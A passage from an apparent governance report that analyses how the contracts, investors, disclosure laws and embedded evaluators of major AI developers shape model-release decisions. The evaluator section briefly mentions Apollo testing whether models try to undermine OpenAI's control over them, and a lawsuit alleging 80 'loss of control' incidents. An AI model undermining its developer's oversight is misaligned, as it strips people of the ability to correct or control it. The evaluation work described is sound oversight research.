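Private developers do not have to publish even the ownership figures that Zuckerberg's opponents use to subtract his votes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. Because High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek did not have to promise outside investors a product or a profit in its early years. The Future of Life Institute lists it simply as a for-profit company. DeepSeek has regularly published the weights of its main models, and forecasters have to rely on that habit because they have nothing better. Such a habit can end in a single day, as Meta's did after its long record with Llama.

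Three researchers founded the French developer Mistral in 2023 and run it with money from outside investors, including the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others, so its founders regularly have to decide whether to release a model's weights, the same choice Zuckerberg faced with Muse Spark. Unlike him, they depend on selling AI, which gives them a stronger reason to keep their most valuable models closed. Their investors may have contractual rights over large decisions, but outsiders may not be able to see the contracts.

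Safe Superintelligence has the narrowest stated goal of all. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 and then changed his mind, founded it with two colleagues in 2024. They promised to work only on safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to sell no other product first. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. As long as he keeps the promise, outsiders can confidently predict that the company will not launch an ordinary chatbot to raise revenue, but they have no way to know when he will judge a superintelligence safe enough to release.

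## Investors, computing suppliers and employees: power that the charter does not show

Microsoft is the largest shareholder in OpenAI but appoints none of its directors. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no votes on ordinary matters. All three still influence what the two developers do, because they supply money and computing power under contracts that set conditions. Employees have influence too, since a developer loses much of its value if its researchers leave.

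### Power by contract

An investor can negotiate a consent right, which requires the company to get the investor's agreement before taking certain steps, such as selling new shares or merging. The investor can then block those steps without winning a vote. OpenAI accepted a comparable limit in 2019, when it gave Microsoft extensive rights over its work in exchange for costly computing power. That partnership restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital until October 2025, according to Fortune.

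A supplier of computing power can decline to sell Anthropic more of it, and Anthropic's directors cannot overrule that decision. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs.

Lenders can set terms that make one decision more expensive than another. In March 2026 the chip designer Broadcom agreed that Anthropic could cover some lease payments by issuing it up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares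 at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest, and conversion would give Broadcom shares worth about $49 billion. If Anthropic withdrew a dangerous model and its revenue fell far enough to miss those conditions, it would owe more interest even if nobody at Broadcom objected.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's old contract gave OpenAI leverage by letting it alone decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early in order to end or change Microsoft's rights. An outsider trying to forecast the declaration had to consider OpenAI's commercial motives as well as the state of the technology.

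The restructuring of October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could no longer decide for itself whether it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, whatever the panel decided. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. PPC Land notes that this earlier end date did not apply to model weights or architecture. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself, subject to limits on computing that OpenAI described as far above what the leading models then needed.

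Microsoft (2025) also listed things that OpenAI could now do, including publishing the weights of models that met certain capability criteria and serving American national security customers on any company's cloud. The earlier contract had presumably restricted both. An outsider trying to predict whether OpenAI would publish a model's weights therefore needed to know the terms of its deal with Microsoft as well as its mission.

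Six months later the two companies changed the terms again. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud as part of a $50 billion deal, and Microsoft had considered suing for breach of contract, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally.

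| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of reaching AGI | Ends the revenue share and Microsoft's research rights, once the panel verifies it | None on Microsoft's licence or the revenue share |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage until 2030, with a cap |
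| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Largely on Microsoft's cloud | On any cloud, but on Microsoft's first |

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Outsiders also gained some certainty, because they can now estimate how long the payments will last without guessing when a panel will recognise AGI, and OpenAI has less reason to time an announcement for commercial advantage. The change did not affect the foundation's right to appoint directors, so someone who followed only OpenAI's formal governance would have missed it.

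Microsoft also has much to lose if OpenAI slows down. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial deals with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at year-end. Microsoft cannot order OpenAI to release a model, but OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and will need growing revenue to pay for them.

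### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

After Anthropic's listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares for business partners. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but that it chose to keep a contractual cap on its ownership. The two companies' notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At the $83 offering price, every $1,000 lent at the lower conversion price became shares worth nearly $40,000.

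Some of Anthropic's investors also sell it computing power. In a single deal in April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years, and Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

Amazon is a shareholder, supplier and competitor of Anthropic, so it is hard to tell what Amazon would want if Anthropic were deciding whether to delay a risky model. As a shareholder, Amazon would want the sales. As a supplier, it is owed a minimum payment whether or not Anthropic launches the model. Because it also builds competing models, it could gain customers from a delay. Google and Microsoft are in much the same position, and Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned"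 with its own (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*).

Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose owner Elon Musk also controls a rival developer. Between May and October 2026 it signed agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. CNA reported that most of an earlier, smaller total could be canceled with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic can give that notice, these payments are among the easiest for it to stop. A competitor could also take away part of Anthropic's capacity within three months if SpaceX has the same right to cancel.

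Anthropic is trying to depend less on Amazon and Google, which are both its suppliers and its rivals, by leasing chips and data centres more directly. These leases may weaken the two companies' hold over it, but they add large fixed payments that would make it somewhat harder for Anthropic to stop its work. The five-year equipment leases alone come to $125.2 billion before interest.

### What a pause would cost

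Anthropic's reported purchase and lease obligations rose from $895.4 billion on 2 November 2026 to $900.9 billion eight days later. Nearly all of the $900.9 billion is for computing, and some payments are due as late as 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). According to CNA, about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. For example, if Anthropic uses less of Google's computing than it promised to buy, it must pay the difference.

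These contracts make a pause more expensive because the developer no longer saves money by using fewer chips. Suppose that holding back a model would cost a developer $100 million in revenue but save it $60 million in computing, for a net cost of $40 million. If the developer has to pay for the computing anyway, the delay costs the full $100 million. In the worked example, with a harm of $50 million and no information about how the developer weighs harm against profit, the chance of release rises from 44% to 67%, even though the directors and the mission stay the same.

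Anthropic has $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year after 30 September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month, based on figures in The Tech Portal. At that rate, its revenue would not quite cover these payments, even before salaries and other costs.

Anthropic could still afford a short pause. On 30 September it had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments, enough to make those payments for about 22 months with no revenue and no other expenses. It has since raised tens of billions more from its listing. But the payments will grow. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to fall due before the end of 2030. If this includes the first year's payments, payments over the next 39 months would average about $9.8 billion a month, and the same cash would last little more than a year.

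The cost also depends on what Anthropic pauses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so if it stopped training a new model, it could recover part of the cost by using many of those chips to serve customers with its existing models. That would become less profitable as rivals released better models. If Anthropic stopped selling, it would still have to pay its bills but would have no income from customers.

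A long pause would also threaten the growth Anthropic needs to cover its spending commitments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Mowshowitz finds another reason in the prospectus for Anthropic to keep training. Its core plan is to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Outsiders should therefore expect that Anthropic could stop a training run for a few weeks but would be unlikely to stop for a year unless its competitors did too.

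According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned its investors that it might put the public benefit first and delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurt near-term shareholder value. The warning does not reduce the cost of a pause.

### Amoral drift

In 2025 the *Harvard Law Review* published an argument about "amoral drift", the process by which investors and employees with equity pull a mission-led company towards profit. This can happen without anyone amending the charter or defeating the people who guard the mission. For example, a company that has promised investors rapid growth may hire managers who are good at achieving it, and those managers then propose plans to the board that depend on more growth. After enough of these decisions, the company may behave like an ordinary business while its stated purpose stays the same.

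Employees' shareholdings could plausibly influence Anthropic's decisions because the sums are so large. Its seven co-founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, and the listing was expected to make thousands of people millionaires on paper, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders may have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee who is waiting until May 2027 to sell shares and buy a house has a personal reason to hope that Anthropic does not announce a long pause before then.

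The argument has several weaknesses as a forecasting tool. It predicts a direction but not a date, so it helps little with any particular release. It is also hard to disprove, because a cautious decision can be explained as good marketing and an ambitious one as evidence of drift. Someone who already owns $20 billion of shares may care less about another billion than about avoiding a disaster. Employees' motives are also hard to separate. OpenAI's staff had a financial interest in the company when they threatened to leave in 2023, but loyalty to Altman would have led them to make the same threat.

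Some employees have also pushed the other way. In July 2026 they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for slower development. If employees cared only about their equity, few who owned shares would have had reason to sign. The letter is weaker evidence of what they would do if it required personal sacrifice, though, because signing a letter is easier than resigning. An industry-wide slowdown would also hurt them less than one at their own company alone, since their employer would not fall behind.

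Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal two months later. The letter may have influenced him, or he may already have agreed with it. On Mowshowitz's reading, his company would slow down only if its rivals did too, so outsiders have not yet seen whether employees can win a unilateral pause. Researchers who threatened to leave over safety would have the most influence if they were hard to replace and had another job to go to. In 2023 Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff jobs within three days. But employees who want the whole industry to slow down may not find a rival much more attractive than their present employer.

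### Money or the charter as a guide

Outsiders could see very little of Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers until just before it listed. In June 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, still expected the listing to reveal the size of Amazon's and Google's investments. The prospectus had a table for contractual obligations, but Anthropic left it blank in its first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the public version of 26 October (The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*). It filled in the table on 2 November, 17 days before trading began. The table's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those contracts have no fixed dollar amounts.

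Outsiders could have found some of this earlier in the suppliers' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Amazon's quarterly report showed $8 billion of Anthropic notes and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A private developer's publicly traded partners may therefore reveal more about it than the developer does, though only what matters to their own shareholders.

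Financial dependence probably predicts most of a company's commercial decisions better than its charter does. It explains why OpenAI had to renegotiate with Microsoft before selling freely on Amazon's cloud, and why Anthropic is likely to keep training and selling new models at close to full speed. The charter is more useful for working out who can dismiss the chief executive or appoint a director. Amazon, for example, could not replace any member of Anthropic's board, however much computing it supplied.

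It is harder to predict whether either company would hold back one very dangerous model. Anthropic has the cash to do it and its directors have the legal right, so the outcome would depend on how serious they thought the danger was. Outsiders know even less about what a pause would cost OpenAI. It has promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services, but until it publishes a prospectus, there is no official total for its obligations or for the amount due within a year.

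## What outsiders can see and who can check it

Outsiders know more about what a pause would cost Anthropic than what it would cost OpenAI, because securities law required Anthropic to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public. Most of what a developer discloses depends on an event such as a listing, a lawsuit or a tax deadline, and much of it arrives after the decision an outsider wanted to forecast.

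### Tax returns and charters

OpenAI's foundation is a nonprofit, so it must file a yearly public return with the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. The return lists the directors, the best-paid staff, grants and related organisations. A charity whose accounts follow the calendar year has until the following May to file, and can extend the deadline to November. The public may therefore not learn of a payment made in January 2025 until November 2026.

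The return also contains a mission statement. In its return for 2024, OpenAI shortened the statement and dropped the word "safely". Readers could see the change, but not the reason for it or whether it would affect any decisions.

Willison points out that public benefit corporations don't file these returns. Delaware requires them to report on their public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. Their charters are easier to get. Willison found Anthropic's in an online folder shared by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had obtained the documents from the state. A charter is available soon after the company files it, but only on request, and hardly anyone requested xAI's for more than a year.

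### Prospectuses and later filings

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus came with 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. The trust agreement, which loops had urged Anthropic to publish, became public on 26 October 2026, three years after the company announced the trust and 24 days before its shares began trading. Rijo's list does not include the Voting Agreement that loops also wanted published, though it may appear under another name.

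Having the documents matters because summaries can differ on important points. The cover of the prospectus says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects only three directors alone. The trust nominates a fourth but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If this is right, the trustees could not replace four directors at will. To dismiss a chief executive against the founders' wishes, they would have to persuade the fourth director already in office. The article gives the founders' share of the vote as 51% when it is 50.1%, so a careful forecaster would check the clause in the filing.

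Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. American rules let a company withhold details that it treats as confidential and that would not matter to investors. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but the targets are blacked out. Outsiders therefore know that a delayed model could cost Anthropic some of this money, but can't work out how long the delay would have to be.

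A prospectus can also contain promises that nobody can enforce. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish accounts every quarter and a longer report every year. It must also announce certain events within four business days, including a change to its charter or the departure of a director, so investors will hear quickly about a resignation like that of Jay Kreps. The list does not include releasing a model or holding one back. A company may have to mention such a decision if it matters enough to investors, but usually after making it.

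### Attorneys general and courts

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask OpenAI for information that nobody else can get, and they receive advance notice of some decisions. The public learns what they know mainly when they go to court. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety record. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged that the July attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the evidence supports that count, it would change an outsider's estimate of how often OpenAI's safeguards fail, but the public learned of it four months after the attack.

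Lawsuits also reveal private messages through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Because Musk sued OpenAI, outsiders could read the texts in which Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed a new board, but not until more than two years after they were sent. Musk lost his case, but the messages remain public.

Discovery is the best source on motives because it can expose private messages, in which people explain themselves to colleagues rather than to the public. But forecasters cannot count on it, because it requires someone with a legal claim and the money to pursue it, and it covers only what is relevant to the case. Executives who expect a lawsuit may also write less down.

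### Laws that apply to every legal form

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

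A forecaster can read a developer's rules before the developer makes a decision, but normally sees the test results only when the model is released. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, unless certain safeguards are in place. The forecaster can predict that the developer will not release such a model without those safeguards, but the developer will know first whether its next model is in that category.

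New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which keeps most of what they submit confidential. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

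These laws apply equally to trust-governed and founder-controlled companies, so a developer's corporate form matters less to what outsiders can read. A cautious developer can still publish only what they require. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. The state laws may also not last. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden much of them.

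### What is public about each developer

The table compares what outsiders can learn about a decision to release a model. "Public" means they can read a reliable answer in advance, and "partly public" means an important piece of that answer is missing.

| Developer | Goal | Who decides | Who can stop a decision | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly public: the charter states a mission, and puts it first on safety, but not how to weigh it against profit elsewhere | Partly public: the boards are known, the limits of managers' authority are not | Partly public: a foundation committee can halt a release, but the contract defining its powers is unpublished | Partly public: reports on models, but no record of the committee's decisions |
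| Anthropic | Partly public: three interests to balance, with no weights | Partly public: rules for electing directors are public, managers' authority less so | Public: the trust and founder agreements are on file | Partly public: risk reports with some passages withheld |
| Google DeepMind | Partly public: profit for Alphabet, but the laboratory's own priorities are unclear | Secret: outsiders cannot tell whose consent a release needs | Partly public: named internal councils, with no published votes | Partly public: reports on models |
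| Meta | Partly public: profit, as Mark Zuckerberg sees it | Public: Zuckerberg | Public: shareholders cannot; a court can if he has a conflict of interest | Partly public: his essays, mostly after the decision |
| xAI | Partly public: SpaceX's mission is too broad to rank its aims | Public: Elon Musk | Public: almost nobody inside SpaceX | Partly public: xAI did not announce that it had dropped its benefit status, let alone explain why |

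No developer has fully published its goal or its reasons. When a founder controls a company, outsiders can easily name the person who decides, and Anthropic has now published more than OpenAI about how its owners could overrule one another. But outsiders can't tell from either fact how the people in charge would weigh a dangerous test result against a year's revenue.

### Two indexes of safety and transparency

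For the AI Safety Index, independent experts grade developers on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to check what a company discloses about its models, including their training data, the computing power behind them and how people use them. The table shows the results both indexes published in December 2025.

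| Developer | Safety Index grade | Transparency Index score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | C | 41 |
| xAI | D | 14 |
| Meta | D | 31 |

The two developers with mission guardians came first in the Safety Index, and the two with a dominant founder came last. But the index partly measures corporate form, because its evidence includes the Future of Life Institute's descriptions of each developer's legal structure. An elaborate structure may therefore raise a grade directly. The sample is also tiny, and founders who care about safety may both choose an unusual structure and test their models more.

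The Transparency Index gives less support to the idea that a company's legal form affects how much it discloses. Google and IBM are both ordinary listed companies. Google scored higher than OpenAI, and IBM scored 95, the highest of the 13 companies, whose average was 41. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, while Anthropic's fell only from 51 to 46. The indicators changed between those years, which may explain part of both declines, but neither company changed its legal form. A company's customers may matter more than its form. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which often ask for documentation before they buy.

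A high score on either index means outsiders have more to read, or that experts think well of a developer's practices. Neither index tests whether anyone can forecast the developer's decisions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can see test results before the public does. Until recently, they often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally. The Hugging Face attack began well before any release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the model alone can't cover.

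In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like its own employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month the five developers in the table and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. Nobody can sue a signatory under the accord for failing to appoint an auditor, though customers and officials can hold the broken promise against it.

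On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

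Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may dispute. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

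METR's access can give readers more information than the public documents do. For an earlier review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of a risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers could not check those passages themselves, but they had the opinion of someone outside Anthropic who had read them.

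OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will examine alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

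Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names. It can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo may describe these limits publicly, so readers can at least judge how much it was able to see.

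Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The criticism seems fair on the published terms, since Anthropic's evaluators can look around much more freely. However, OpenAI calls the programme a first phase.

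Developers have legitimate security reasons to limit evaluators' access. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An evaluator with broad access to several competing developers would be an attractive target. Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a redaction was made for that reason or for security.

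### Who picks and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A developer could therefore favour lenient ones or drop a critical one, even if it never interferes with a report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets criteria that limit this choice. Evaluators should have the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, and should not own shares in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Unlike METR, Faculty is a commercial company that needs to keep its clients.

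METR's money comes from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), they include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a hidden conflict of interest. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved shares in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Bass claimed that this wealth helps fund two philanthropic organisations close to the couple, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. If so, a harsh report on Anthropic could reduce the wealth of METR's backers. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the accusation without verifying it,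 and cites Forbes' estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

METR says that it accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, and that nobody has paid it for an assessment that names a company. It does accept free use of the companies' models for testing. Moskovitz says that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving says that the shares did not go to his organisation. Tax records don't show where the shares are held, because Good Ventures' latest return names hundreds of listed stocks but groups private investments under general headings.

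Bass has shown at most an indirect link. METR has several other donors, and a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares might still want the truth about Anthropic's risks. The social ties are better documented. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI laboratory staff. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this note in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who normally can't audit somebody they have lived with or dated.

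According to Mowshowitz, a METR review in October questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Either an honest evaluator or one reluctant to offend could have written that. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be more informative, especially if Anthropic published it.

SE Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at its own discretion. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic's agreement with METR was to last eight weeks, according to Protos. METR also can't order Anthropic to stop a release. It can only report what it finds, so it helps a forecaster mainly by making a false claim about safety more likely to be exposed.

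### Audits required by law

Legislation could make evaluators' position more secure. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a developer cannot cancel them after a bad result. The audits will cover the past year, so they will seldom reveal a decision in advance. They will show whether a developer kept its own rules, which outsiders can use to judge how much weight to give those rules in future.

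Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who may check AI developers. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and that certification give developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would give developers a reason to seek inspection, but they might also look for the most lenient approved body. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. The register would help most if auditors with bad records lost future work, even from developers that would prefer an auditor who keeps quiet about problems.

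In a financial audit, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and legal penalties are supposed to keep the auditor honest. METR does not take payment from the companies it evaluates, but it faces no such penalties. A regulator could instead assign auditors and collect a fee from every developer, so that no developer could replace an auditor for being strict. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and the auditors would still have to compete with developers to hire people who understand the most advanced models.

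### Publishing agreements and locking charters

Publishing governance agreements does a company little harm and helps forecasters a lot. Anthropic released its trust agreement only when it was about to list its shares, and its business has continued. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content moderation from outside the company, has also published the agreement of the trust behind it, including the trustees' powers to vote and to amend the board's company agreement. OpenAI could do the same with the contract that defines its safety committee's powers. It might need to withhold details of security procedures, but publishing the rule for halting a release is unlikely to help an attacker.

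Investor agreements are harder to disclose because they contain prices that competitors could use. A developer could still reveal which decisions need an investor's consent while leaving out what the investor paid. Outsiders need to know those consent rights to work out who can stop a decision.

Locking promises into a charter would make a developer's decisions easier to predict than publishing them would, but it could also lock in mistakes. Suppose a developer has a safety rule covering 100 future decisions, and following it would be right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. If the developer can't change the rule, outsiders predict all 100 decisions correctly and the developer makes 20 mistakes. If the developer can change the rule, it drops the rule in the 20 cases where the rule is wrong, but it may also be tempted to do so in cases where the rule is right but expensive to follow. If it gives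 in 10 times, it makes only 10 mistakes, and outsiders who expect it to follow the rule are right 70% of the time. If it gives in 30 times, it makes 30 mistakes, and those outsiders are right 50% of the time, no better than chance. So whether to lock the rule depends on whether the rule is more likely to be wrong than the developer is to abandon it when it is right.

Anthropic has generally chosen flexibility. The latest version of its safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own, which Amodei defended as a necessary adjustment. The company's prospectus describes some governance provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The case for flexibility is strong for technical rules, since a test that measures danger well today may be useless for next year's models. It is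 weaker for rules about who appoints directors or who must be told about a safety problem, which don't depend on the technology in the same way. But an unamendable trust would leave nobody able to act if its trustees turned out to be incompetent.

A company could instead keep the power to amend its charter but promise to announce any amendment publicly before it takes effect. OpenAI's foundation already has to give California's attorney general advance notice of some changes, but it does not have to tell the public. SB 53 requires developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days of making them. If xAI had given the public 90 days' notice that it was giving up its benefit status, its customers could have asked why while it still had time to reconsider.

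## How well structures and promises have predicted decisions

A promise that a developer can amend helps a forecaster only if the developer tends to keep it. Since early 2025, the largest developers have made several decisions that tested their promises or outsiders' beliefs about their motives. The table compares three ways of forecasting these decisions. A profit forecast assumes that the developer will do whatever is most profitable, a mission forecast starts from its stated purpose, and a policy forecast assumes that it will keep following its published rules. The verdicts involve some hindsight, and "unclear" means that a careful reader could have argued for either outcome.

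| Decision | Profit forecast | Mission forecast | Policy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons (February 2025) | Right | Unclear | Wrong |
| OpenAI allows itself weaker safeguards if a rival releases a risky model (April 2025) | Right | Unclear | Wrong |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Right | Unclear | Wrong |
| Anthropic refuses the Department of War's terms (February 2026) | Wrong | Unclear | Right |
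| OpenAI reaches an agreement with the Department | Right | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (2026) | Unclear | Right | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Unclear | Right | Unclear |
| Meta delays a Muse model (2026) | Unclear | Meta has no comparable mission | Unclear |

### Three promises that developers changed

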